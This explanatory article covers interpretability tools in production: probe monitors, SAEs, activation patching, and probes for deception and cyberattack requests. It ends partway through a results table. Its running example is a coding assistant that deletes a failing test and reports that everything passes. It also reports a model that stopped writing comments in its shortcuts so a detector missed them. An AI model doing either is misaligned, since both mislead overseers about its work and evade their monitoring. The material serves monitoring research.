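# Interpretability tools in production: probe monitors, activation patching and feature dashboards

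## Activations, features and what counts as production use

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes between its input and its output. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots and coding assistants, computes new long lists of numbers for every piece of text. Interpretability tools read or change those numbers, and some developers now use these tools on models that serve people or are about to. Probe monitors are small classifiers that read the numbers and raise an alarm. Activation patching copies numbers from one run of a model into another to find the part of the model responsible for a fault. Feature dashboards are pages that show which concepts a model represents as it works.

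Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a program, and one test still fails after its edits. The assistant usually reports the failure, but sometimes it deletes the test and reports that everything passes, in a message that looks just like the one it writes after an honest repair. This is an example of reward hacking, which means passing the grader without doing the task. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied reward hacking in a similar case. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had up to three rounds of writing and testing to solve each programming problem, and in one version of the set-up it could edit the test file as well as the solution.

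### From tokens to activations

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Most large language models are transformers, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out a way of looking at that architecture which suits interpretability well. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's own vector, and each layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After n pairs of layers, the stream at one position is

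xₙ = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

where x₀ is the starting vector, and a and m are the outputs of the two kinds of layer.

The a terms come from attention layers. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, and a head moves information by reading from the stream at one token and writing to it at another. In the coding example, a head might carry information about a failed test from the line of test output to the place where the assistant is writing its report. The m terms come from MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on one position at a time and typically have four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into a score for every possible next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

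An *activation* is the vector that a model computes at a given layer and token position. Elhage and colleagues note that these vectors range from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-3 had 96 layers, so even a short conversation produces far more numbers than anyone could read. A *component* is any part of the model that researchers can study on its own, such as one attention head or one MLP layer.

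Because the residual stream is a running sum, whatever a layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. A classifier attached at layer 18 may pick up something that an attention head wrote at layer 5. This makes faults easier to detect, but the classifier's position is little help in finding where they began.

### Why a concept can be a direction

An activation is also a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and most of these tools rely on the working assumption that concepts correspond to directions in that space. The idea is older than transformers. In earlier language models, researchers found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed step changed the gender of a word. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes the idea by describing an activation h as the sum of the vectors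 for the concepts it encodes, with one vector per concept.

If a model represents concepts as directions in its activations, a single dot product can read one. Suppose an activation is 3 times a vector for "a test failed" plus 2 times a vector for "this is Python", and the two vectors have length one and are at right angles. The dot product of the activation with the first vector is 3, and the Python part adds nothing. Layers read the residual stream through the same kind of linear operation, which is some reason to expect training to put useful information in this form. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a model moving thousands of sliders at once, one for each direction.

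The assumption that features are directions does not always hold. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples such as the circular arrangement of the days of the week in language models have refuted the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim becomes testable only once researchers specify the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the data.

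How a feature is defined can greatly affect how accurately a classifier reads it from a model's activations. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a model trained on records of Othello games. A linear classifier was right 62–75% of the time when it had to tell whether a square held a white or a black stone. Accuracy rose to 99% when it had to tell whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

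Jiang and colleagues found something similar with the deleted tests. They scored monitors by AUC, which is the share of shortcut-honest pairs of attempts in which the monitor gives the shortcut the higher score, so 0.5 is chance. On problems where the model could edit the tests, monitors trained only on successful shortcuts scored between 0.133 and 0.650 at detecting shortcut attempts in general. Monitors trained on all attempts, including failed ones, scored 0.962 to 0.998.

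### Sparse autoencoders and features

Both experiments began with a concept that a person had chosen and labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without labels. It is needed because a single number in an activation seldom means anything by itself. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains that one position in the vector may respond to many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles.

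An SAE is a small network with two layers. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, which the developer Anthropic was then serving to users. The first layer, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes a value for each of a very large number of features:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned direction and bᵢ a learned offset. Feature i stays at zero unless x points far enough along eᵢ. The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from those values:

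x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction in the learned dictionary, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small, on average over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with every active feature, and λ sets its weight relative to the error. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features for every token, and none of them would need to mean anything. The penalty includes the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the dictionary direction, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and stretching every dᵢ to match, which would leave the rebuilt vector unchanged. Some SAEs drop the penalty and instead keep only the largest feature values,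 setting the rest to zero.

A *feature* is one direction in this dictionary, and its value measures how strongly it is present in a given activation. Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones were also on similar bridges and other monuments. Increasing its value made the model write about the bridge, so the feature affected the output as well as correlating with the input.

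The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so as much as 35% of it may lie outside the dictionary. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active over ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues also found features for deception, but warned against reading much into their existence, since a model can represent deception without deceiving. Similarly, a feature for deleting tests could be active in the coding assistant because the user has just written about deleting tests.

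### Counting mistakes

A monitor's *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its *false-negative rate* is the share of harmful cases it misses. Among Jiang and colleagues' monitors that need no extra pass through the model, the best one combines activations with simple features of the finished files. It caught 99% of shortcuts at a false-positive rate of 1%. The table applies those two rates to 10,000 imagined sessions, in 100 of which the assistant hides a failed test.

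| | Assistant hid a failed test | Assistant was honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 99 | 198 |
| No alarm | 1 | 9,801 | 9,802 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The false-negative rate is 1 in 100 and the false-positive rate is 99 in 9,900, so both are 1%. Yet half the alarms are wrong, because honest sessions are much more common. The *flag rate*, the share of all sessions with an alarm, is just under 2%. Developers often publish only the flag rate, since they can count alarms on real traffic without knowing which were right.

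The assumption that one session in a hundred involves cheating matches the rate of about 1% that Jiang and colleagues gave for shortcuts when the prompt made the tests read-only and gave no permission to cheat. Their main prompts told the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and about a fifth of the runs in their test set contained a shortcut. At that frequency, about 96% of alarms would be right. They did not measure how often deployed assistants cheat or how accurate the monitor is when used on them.

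### Four settings that all go by "production"

The word covers at least four situations, and the same error can be trivial in one and expensive in another.

In **live user traffic**, a monitor sees every request. A false alarm affects an innocent user, while a missed attack may help an attacker. Google DeepMind uses probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. To choose the alarm threshold, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks a weight of 2. They would accept blocking an occasional harmless security question, but almost never an everyday request.

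Computing costs also matter when a monitor runs continuously. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that Anthropic's earlier safeguard against requests for help with weapons refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which limited its use. In a trial on production traffic, its replacement flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

In a **training run** that uses reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A false alarm from a monitor doesn't affect users, but a researcher has to spend time reading a transcript. If the monitor misses cheating that the grader rewarded, the reward stays in place and the model learns to cheat. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that accompanies the model, has a section on large-scale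 monitoring of activations in training transcripts. According to *Section 4b*, a third party's summary of the card, an automated pipeline periodically sampled transcripts and picked out those with unusually high values on features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking.

Making the monitor's alarm part of the reward makes things worse, because training then favors cheating that the monitor misses. Jiang and colleagues tried this in the laboratory with a detector based on word frequencies. By step 240, the model had largely stopped writing comments in its shortcuts, the detector scored 339 of 344 shortcuts as honest, and cheating was back to 46% of passing solutions. An activation-based monitor not used in the reward still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. But a strong penalty based on such a monitor reduced the cheating share from 82–91% to 1–5%.

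Before release, a small number of people review a finished or nearly finished model, and they don't need to work quickly. A false lead wastes days of their work, but a fault they miss reaches every user at once. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with SAE features, attribution graphs (diagrams of how features influence one another) and activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations). Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a method for reading activations as sentences, which helped researchers find the training data that made an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answer English questions in other languages. This is the developer's own account of a single case, without an error rate.

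Finally, probes can run in **a customer's own product**. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, uses probes it built with the interpretability company Goodfire to filter personal data out of messages to its AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that the partners cared most about avoiding misses, because a miss lets somebody's address through while a false alarm removes a harmless word. In Gemini's case, false alarms were the greater concern. Rakuten's probes read a second, smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which processes the same messages alongside the main one. This works for spotting an address in a text, but it would be a poor way to catch an assistant hiding a failed test, because the second model has access only to the text and not to the computation that produced it.

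### Three questions about one assistant

A probe can indicate whether the coding assistant is hiding a test *now*. Jiang and colleagues' activation-only probe needs about 3 milliseconds and no extra run of the model. When they replayed the first three quarters of the final turn, the probe already reached an AUC of 0.949, although they did not establish that the score rises before the shortcut begins. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) first pass the activations through SAEs, then train a classifier on the result. A developer could use either score to stop the session or call in a human reviewer.

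Neither score shows where the behaviour comes from, because the residual stream mixes the output of every earlier layer. To look for the source, the developer uses patching. They take two nearly identical sessions, one in which the assistant reports the failure and one in which it hides it, and copy the activation of a single component from the honest session into the other. If the report changes, that component is a candidate for repair.

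A dashboard helps a developer examine what the model represents at the moment it deletes the test. It would list the active features with their labels, which are guesses that need checking. According to *Section 4b*, a similar case occurred during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model deleted a test file that it had been told to leave alone, and its written reasoning did not mention grading. However, an activation verbaliser, a model trained to describe activations in sentences, produced phrases about being penalised for deleting tests on roughly a tenth of the tokens. If the phrases had been about obsolete code instead, a developer would have had more reason to suspect that the model had misread the instruction than that it was hiding something.

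## What an activation probe measures

An activation probe, the classifier inside a probe monitor, estimates from a model's activations whether a text has some property, such as asking for help with an attack. The simplest kind, the linear probe, computes

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is an activation, w holds one weight for each dimension of x, and b is a single offset. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For example, 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. Developers treat p as the estimated probability that the text has the property. Activations in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, have 5,376 dimensions, so a linear probe on one layer consists of 5,377 numbers.

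The probe scores an activation x using only the dot product w · x, so two activations with the same dot product get the same score, however much they differ otherwise.

### Fitting the weights

To make a probe, a developer collects texts that have the property, labelled y = 1, and texts that lack it, labelled y = 0. They run the model on each text and record its activations at one layer, without changing the model. A text of 100 tokens yields 100 activation vectors, which the developer can average into one, although other ways of combining tokens often work better. Developers choose the layer by trial. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B after repeatedly training probes on four fifths of their data and testing them on the remaining fifth.

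Training then looks for the w and b that make the cross-entropy small:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

For each text, only one of the two terms is nonzero. A text that has the property adds 0.11 to the sum if the probe gives it p = 0.9 and 2.30 if the probe gives it p = 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most. In basic gradient descent, each example shifts w by a small multiple of (y − p)x, which moves w towards the activations of positive examples that scored too low and away from those of negative examples that scored too high. The formula includes the labels but not the reasons for them, so anything that separates the two groups of texts will reduce the loss, whether it is the intended property, a style of writing or a single word.

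Finally, the developer sets a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. This requires data the probe wasn't trained on, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit peculiarities of its training examples and then perform better on them than on new text. Developers commonly decide what rate of false alarms they can tolerate, then find the threshold that produces that rate on ordinary conversations. Cunningham and colleagues compared their classifiers at thresholds where each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

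### Monitors that read text instead

A **text classifier** does a similar job to a probe using only the text. McKenzie and colleagues built theirs from language models by replacing the last layer, which scores possible next tokens, with a linear classifier and then training the whole model on labelled texts. Like a probe, the resulting model ends in a linear classifier, but it is a separate network that has been trained for the task and has to process the conversation itself.

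A **prompted judge** is a general-purpose language model instructed to assess the conversation, so it needs no training. McKenzie and colleagues gave each judge two possible continuations, one describing the conversation as high-stakes and one as low-stakes, and compared the probabilities it assigned them. This also avoided refusals, which were common with such material.

A **chain-of-thought monitor** reads the reasoning that the monitored model writes before it answers. This can reveal a plan that the answer leaves out, but only if the model writes the plan down. Claude Mythos Preview did not write down its plan when it deleted the test file. Researchers also use "chain of thought" for the reasoning that a judge itself writes before giving its verdict. When McKenzie and colleagues compared six judges with and without this reasoning, it substantially improved only one.

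A probe could in principle detect something that appears in none of these texts. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states show up only in activations, and they argue for probes mostly on the grounds that probes take little compute.

### What a probe costs

A model computes its activations anyway when it answers a user, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues calculate this extra work for a probe that reads the concatenated activations of every layer. In a model with 46 layers of width 4,096, the probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each of the 46 × 4,096 activations, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, about 21,000 times as many.

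Cunningham and colleagues give these dimensions for Gemma 3 27B, but McKenzie and colleagues list 62 layers of width 5,376 for the same model. With those figures the probe takes about 667,000 operations, still 12,000 times fewer than the classifier. Probes that read a single layer take even fewer operations. The one McKenzie and colleagues used most takes about 16,000 per token, a millionth of what a judge with 8 billion parameters takes.

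These comparisons assume that getting the activations takes no extra compute. Rakuten has to run a second model to get activations for its probes, so it loses most of the compute savings. A judge also needs extra compute, even if it is the same model as the one it monitors, because it has to process the conversation again together with its instructions.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues tested how accurately probes detect high-stakes interactions, meaning conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. These include malicious requests as well as innocent ones, such as requests for medical or investment advice.

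Their training data is synthetic. When they asked GPT-4o directly for examples, the results relied too much on particular words. So they first had it invent pairs of situations, such as a town that finds illegal chemical waste in the sea and a school whose composting project is losing volunteers. GPT-4o then wrote messages that people in those situations might send, in four languages and in varying tones and lengths. A classifier that only counted words was right on 88.9% of the training data. It treated "crisis" and "emergency" as signs of high stakes and "whiskers" as a sign of low stakes. The researchers removed the examples that depended most on such words and those that GPT-4o rated as borderline. The finished set has about 8,000 examples.

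The researchers used six other datasets for testing. Five contain text that people wrote or spoke, including medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, and social media posts about mental health. The sixth contains synthetic conversations with models that use tools. GPT-4o again labeled the examples, and the researchers kept equal numbers of high- and low-stakes ones. When they checked 20 examples from each dataset by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with one another 78%.

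The paper compared six ways of turning a whole conversation into one score. The three that take every token into account did best, and reading only the last token did consistently poorly. Most of the experiments used an attention probe, which learns one direction for scoring tokens and another for weighting them. This probe's average AUC was 0.916 on the six test sets, compared with more than 0.99 on synthetic text like its training data. A probe on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B still reached 0.887.

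The attention probe did better than language models with one billion parameters and about as well as medium-sized ones. A prompted Llama 3.3 70B beat it, although the paper reports the Llama model's AUC as both 0.929 and 0.970. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. If one conversation in a hundred were high-stakes, the probe would raise 43 correct alarms and 99 false ones in every 10,000 conversations. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

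They then combined the probe with a language model. The probe scored every conversation, the language model assessed only those with scores closest to the median, and the system averaged the two scores for those conversations. When the language model was a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, having it assess 40% of the cases worked as well as using it alone on all of them. A fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B also improved the result, even though it was less accurate than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. No combination beat the prompted 70B model. The median picks out unclear cases here because half of the test data is high-stakes. In real traffic the median conversation would be an ordinary one, and McKenzie and colleagues do not recommend this rule for deployment.

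Labelled examples from the test settings helped a lot. Adding 32 already improved the probe, and with more it overtook the 70B judge.

Some of the probe's mistakes came from single words. It flagged a question about fetching a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not the same question without the word "emergency". It could also fail to flag prompts in favour of "responsible money laundering". Hiding a request for help with harassing people behind a request for a travel itinerary also lowered the score.

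### More computation for unclear cases

A linear probe adds up the evidence from each dimension separately, so it can't give one sign more weight because another is present. A question about a toxic gas and a question about a building's ventilation may each be innocent, and a monitor should worry more about the two together than their separate scores suggest. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend the linear probe with terms for combinations:

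s = b + w · x + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ · x)ᵏ

Here k runs from 2 to 5, r runs from 1 to 64, and p = σ(s) as before. Each uₖᵣ is a learned direction and each λₖᵣ a learned weight. Squaring uₖᵣ · x multiplies every pair of dimensions together, and cubing it does the same for every triple. Learning a separate weight for each pair would require about 29 million parameters on Gemma 3 27B. With 64 directions for each power, the whole classifier has 1.4 million parameters.

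Oldfield and colleagues fit the linear probe first and freeze it, then fit the squared terms to improve on it, and so on up to the fifth power. As a result, the monitor can stop after any power and still have a usable score. It stops once the score is within a set margin of 0 or 1. If the margin is 0.1, the monitor stops after the linear step for a prompt that scores 0.03, but goes on to the squared terms for one that scores 0.4.

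Oldfield and colleagues tested this on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them adversarial. Early stopping often matched the full polynomial with little more computation than the linear probe. However, the full polynomial scored only slightly higher than the linear probe on F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Linear probes on four models scored between 83.2 and 88.0, and the full polynomials added between 0.04 and 1.35 points. But for a few kinds of harm, such as revealing private information about a person, accuracy rose by almost ten percentage points.

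Changing the data made a much bigger difference. The linear probe on Gemma scored 97.8 on prompts held back from the training set and 88.0 on the official test set. On ToxicChat, another collection of prompts, only 33% of a linear probe's alarms and 44% of the polynomial's were correct. Oldfield and colleagues attribute this mainly to different definitions of harm. For example, ToxicChat labels a request for bikini wallpapers as harmless, but the polynomial trained on WildGuardMix flags it. The probe had learned WildGuardMix's labelling policy, which a developer may not share.

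On WildGuardMix itself, a linear probe scored 86.9 and GPT-4o mini, as a prompted judge, scored 86.6. The easier conditions may help explain why this result looks better for probes than the one on high-stakes conversations. These probes were trained on tens of thousands of prompts from the same collection, while McKenzie and colleagues trained theirs on synthetic text and tested them on real text.

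### Deception, or text about deception

Harm and high stakes are mostly visible in what people write. Deception is harder to detect, because a false statement is deceptive only if the model believes something else. The best-known attempt is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes where a model deceived spontaneously, such as in an insider trading scenario.

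Such a probe may learn to recognize stories about deception, with their villains, high stakes and gloomy tone, rather than deception itself. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge their probes can respond to the topic. Gupta and colleagues ran two of these probes on honest texts that resemble deceptive ones, including sarcasm and role-play, and often got high false-positive rates. Stakes are a plausible source of confusion, since McKenzie and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings of stakes rose with deception in some of the datasets from Goldowsky-Dill's project, though they fell with it in another. In the datasets where the two rose together, a probe for high stakes could appear to detect deception.

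*AgentDecept* (2026) applied probes to the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while that model processed records of what agents running on Google's Gemini had done. A probe for falsification reached an AUC of 0.979. GLM had not falsified anything itself, so the signal must have been in the text of the records. Such a probe could still help an auditor, but it does not show what Gemini represented when it acted.

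An AUC of 0.979 also doesn't guarantee a good alarm. The probe caught 56.8% of the falsifications when its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, including many with far more false alarms than a developer could accept.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate truth from the features that usually accompany it. It had three models answer factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once in a role that rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A probe could tell the resulting 8,916 answers apart just by detecting the instruction to play a role, so a second version put the true and the false answer after the same role instruction. Many of the eight published probes the paper tested failed, particularly in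 this second version.

To find out why, they built three further tests:

- Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the wrong answer becomes the more likely one.
- The model plays somebody who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so.
- The model must give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer breaks this rule, "(13)", and the wrong one follows it, "[11]".

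Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. Many probes tracked obedience to instructions or the likelihood of the answer, which usually go together with truth in the training data.

Whether the role-play results count as failures depends on how a lie is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues call an answer a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. A model that plays a flat-earther at a user's request is lying by this definition, although it deceives nobody. They defend the definition on safety grounds, since the user gets the same false information either way. The test with brackets is stronger evidence of failure, because a probe that rates "[11]" as more truthful than "(13)" is not measuring truth under any definition.

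Better training data may fix part of this. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts and answers that conflict with instructions, and it passed all three tests. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) reports that deception probes with AUCs above 0.96 on clean benchmarks were fragile on other text. After training on varied styles, they averaged AUCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles not in their training data.

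Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, are more optimistic about what the probes detect. They found that the choice of instructions used to produce honest and deceptive examples explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance, and they argue that these instructions capture the intent to deceive rather than particular content. But they don't think one probe can cover every kind of deception. A single universal probe raised AUC by only 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception raised it by up to 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit because they picked these probes after seeing the results, but tests on synthetic data suggest that a developer who knows the type in advance could reach it.

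To show that a probe detects more than a text monitor could, researchers need deceptive answers that the transcript doesn't give away. *Telling FIBS* (2026) creates them from multiple-choice questions. It keeps only questions that the model answers the same way ten times out of ten, then adds a hint that pushes the model towards another answer. It samples each hinted prompt up to 16 times to get both honest and deceptive answers, which yields 197 to 601 usable questions per model. *Telling FIBS* claims that probes catch deception the model never puts into words. The probes can't succeed on this test by detecting a difference in topic, because both kinds of answer follow the same prompt. They might still be detecting whether the model went along with the hint, since it does so only in the deceptive answers.

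### Correlation and cause

A high test score is evidence that, on texts of the kind tested and with the labels used, w · x tends to be higher when the property is present. It doesn't establish that the model uses the direction w, because training the probe selects for a direction that separates the examples, whether or not that direction affects the model's output.

Some checks can narrow the possibilities. *Caught in the Act* (2025) applies iterative nullspace projection to deception probes on six models. This method removes everything along w from the activations, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats. If the later probes also work, w was only one of several directions that would have worked, though this is still evidence about correlation.

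To find out what causes a behaviour, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* probes for deception and also steers it by altering activations, and finds that success at one doesn't always go with success at the other. It also cites work by Galeone and colleagues, who found that whether a model recognises a subject and whether it refuses to answer questions about that subject are represented along perpendicular directions. A probe on the recognition direction might predict refusals well, but pushing activations along that direction would not directly move them along the refusal direction.

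A correlation that persists in use may be enough for an alarm. A probe that detects the coding assistant hiding failed tests is useful even if it responds to some side effect of hiding them. But it is a poor guide to fixing the behavior. If the developer removes the direction w from the assistant's activations at the layer the probe reads, w · x is always zero and the probe gives every session the same score, σ(b), but the assistant may still hide failed tests.

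## Scoring long inputs with the Gemini probes

A probe scores every token, but a monitor has to produce one verdict for the whole input. How the monitor combines the scores matters little for a short question. But Gemini accepts inputs of up to about a million tokens, enough for several code repositories, and a request for help with an attack may take up only twenty tokens. Kramár and colleagues found that some standard probes, when trained on short text, miss nearly all such requests. Their probes read activations from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts, not in Gemini's answers.

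### Combining the token scores

The simplest rule is the mean. If token j has the score sⱼ = w · xⱼ and the input has n tokens, the input's score is

S = (1/n) Σⱼ sⱼ

Suppose a 10,000-token input contains a 20-token request for help with an attack, and the rest is harmless code. The probe scores each token in the request +5 and each of the other 9,980 tokens −1. The mean score is (100 − 9,980)/10,000, or about −0.99, so a monitor that flags inputs with a mean above 0 misses the attack. Lowering the threshold would hardly help, because the attack raised the mean by only 0.012, and the means of harmless inputs probably differ by more than that.

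Researchers at Anthropic proposed an exponential moving average for long inputs. It updates a running value at each token and takes the highest value it reaches:

Eⱼ = α sⱼ + (1 − α) Eⱼ₋₁, S = maxⱼ Eⱼ

Kramár and colleagues set α to 0.5, so each new token's score counts for half of the updated E. In the example, E rises from −1 to 2 at the first harmful token and to 3.5 at the second, then approaches 5, so the monitor catches the attack however much code surrounds it.

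An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. Kramár and colleagues first pass each activation through a small network with two layers, which turns xⱼ into a shorter vector yⱼ. Their version has several heads, and each head h has its own scoring direction vₕ and weighting direction qₕ:

S = Σₕ [Σⱼ exp(qₕ · yⱼ) (vₕ · yⱼ)] / [Σⱼ exp(qₕ · yⱼ)]

This delays the dilution but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a probe has one head, and qₕ · yⱼ is 5 higher for the harmful tokens than for the rest. Each harmful token then has e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of a harmless one. Among 10,000 tokens, the 20 harmful ones have 23% of the total weight and the score is about +0.37, which is enough to trigger an alarm. Among a million tokens, they have 0.3% of the weight and the score falls to −0.98.

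The MultiMax probe, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, drops the weights and takes the highest-scoring token for each head:

S = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

The probe they selected for further experiments, the max-of-rolling-means attention probe, slides a window of ten tokens along the input. For a single head, the window that ends at token t has the score

Rₜ = Σⱼ aⱼ (v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ aⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q · yⱼ)

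with both sums running over the ten tokens in the window. The input's score is the highest Rₜ. In the example, some windows contain only harmful tokens, so both this rule and a one-head MultiMax probe give +5, whether the input has ten thousand tokens or a million.

None of these rules requires the monitor to store a million activations. For an attention probe, each head can keep a running average A and a running total of the weights, Z. When a new token arrives with weight a and score v, the monitor adds a to Z and then updates the average:

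A ← A + (a/Z)(v − A)

It can then discard the token's activation. The rolling probe also has to store the last ten tokens' scores and weights, and the highest window score so far.

### One bad token in a million

Rules that take a maximum have the opposite fault. A long input has more tokens that could set off a false alarm, and one is enough. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm in n tokens is

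1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

Suppose a probe flags an input if any token scores above a threshold, and each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so. TheRISK of wrongly flagging a harmless input is then 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and about 63% for a million. A probe that seems reliable on short questions could therefore wrongly flag most harmless inputs that fill Gemini's context.

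The window protects against isolated errors. If one harmless token scores +5 and its nine neighbours score −1, a plain average over the ten is −0.4, so the monitor does not flag the input. The average rises above zero only if two such errors occur within ten tokens. If errors were independent, that would happen in about nine of every million inputs of this length. The exponential moving average offers much less protection, since a single +5 raises it from −1 to 2.

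Real errors are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism. For example, a code repository may include a security tutorial with dozens of suspicious tokens in a row, and averaging over ten of them wouldn't lower the score. The attention weights can also undo the benefit of the window if a single bad token has much more weight than its neighbours.

### Training and test data that differ on purpose

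Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier is trained on and the data it is used on. To measure its effect, Kramár and colleagues built test sets that differ from the training and validation sets. They trained the probes on about 3,200 short or multi-turn examples, chose thresholds on the validation set, and measured errors on the test sets. No prompt appears in more than one of the training, validation and test splits.

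The ordinary prompts in the training set come from one Google product, while those in the validation and test sets include traffic from another. The ordinary validation prompts are unrelated to coding, and the ordinary test prompts are all coding prompts. Other test prompts are harmless security questions, such as how attackers exploited a known vulnerability in the 2017 Equifax breach. There are also conversations that become malicious over several turns, and the training data has only 41 of these.

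The main comparison uses probes trained without long inputs. To make long test prompts, the researchers surrounded short requests with public code repositories. The harmless prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful prompts, the request comes at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository. This tests whether a probe can find one harmful passage in a large amount of code. It is a weaker test of whether a probe can detect a harmful purpose spread over many small steps in a long session.

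Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe with 100 random seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Choosing among seeds typically lowered the test error by only about 0.3 percentage points. The type of probe mattered much more, with a median test error of 6.4% for linear probes with mean aggregation and 2.7% for the selected type.

These test errors are weighted averages of nine error rates. The stated weights are the same as those used to choose the threshold: 50 for ordinary false alarms, 5 for misses and 2 for false alarms on security questions.

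### What the probes missed

The table gives four of the nine error rates and the weighted test error, all in percent. The last three rows are for Gemini models that Kramár and colleagues prompted to judge the same inputs.

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
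| Linear, mean | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 6.18 |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 1.01 | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.73 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.76 | 15.31 | 0.4 | 5.35 |
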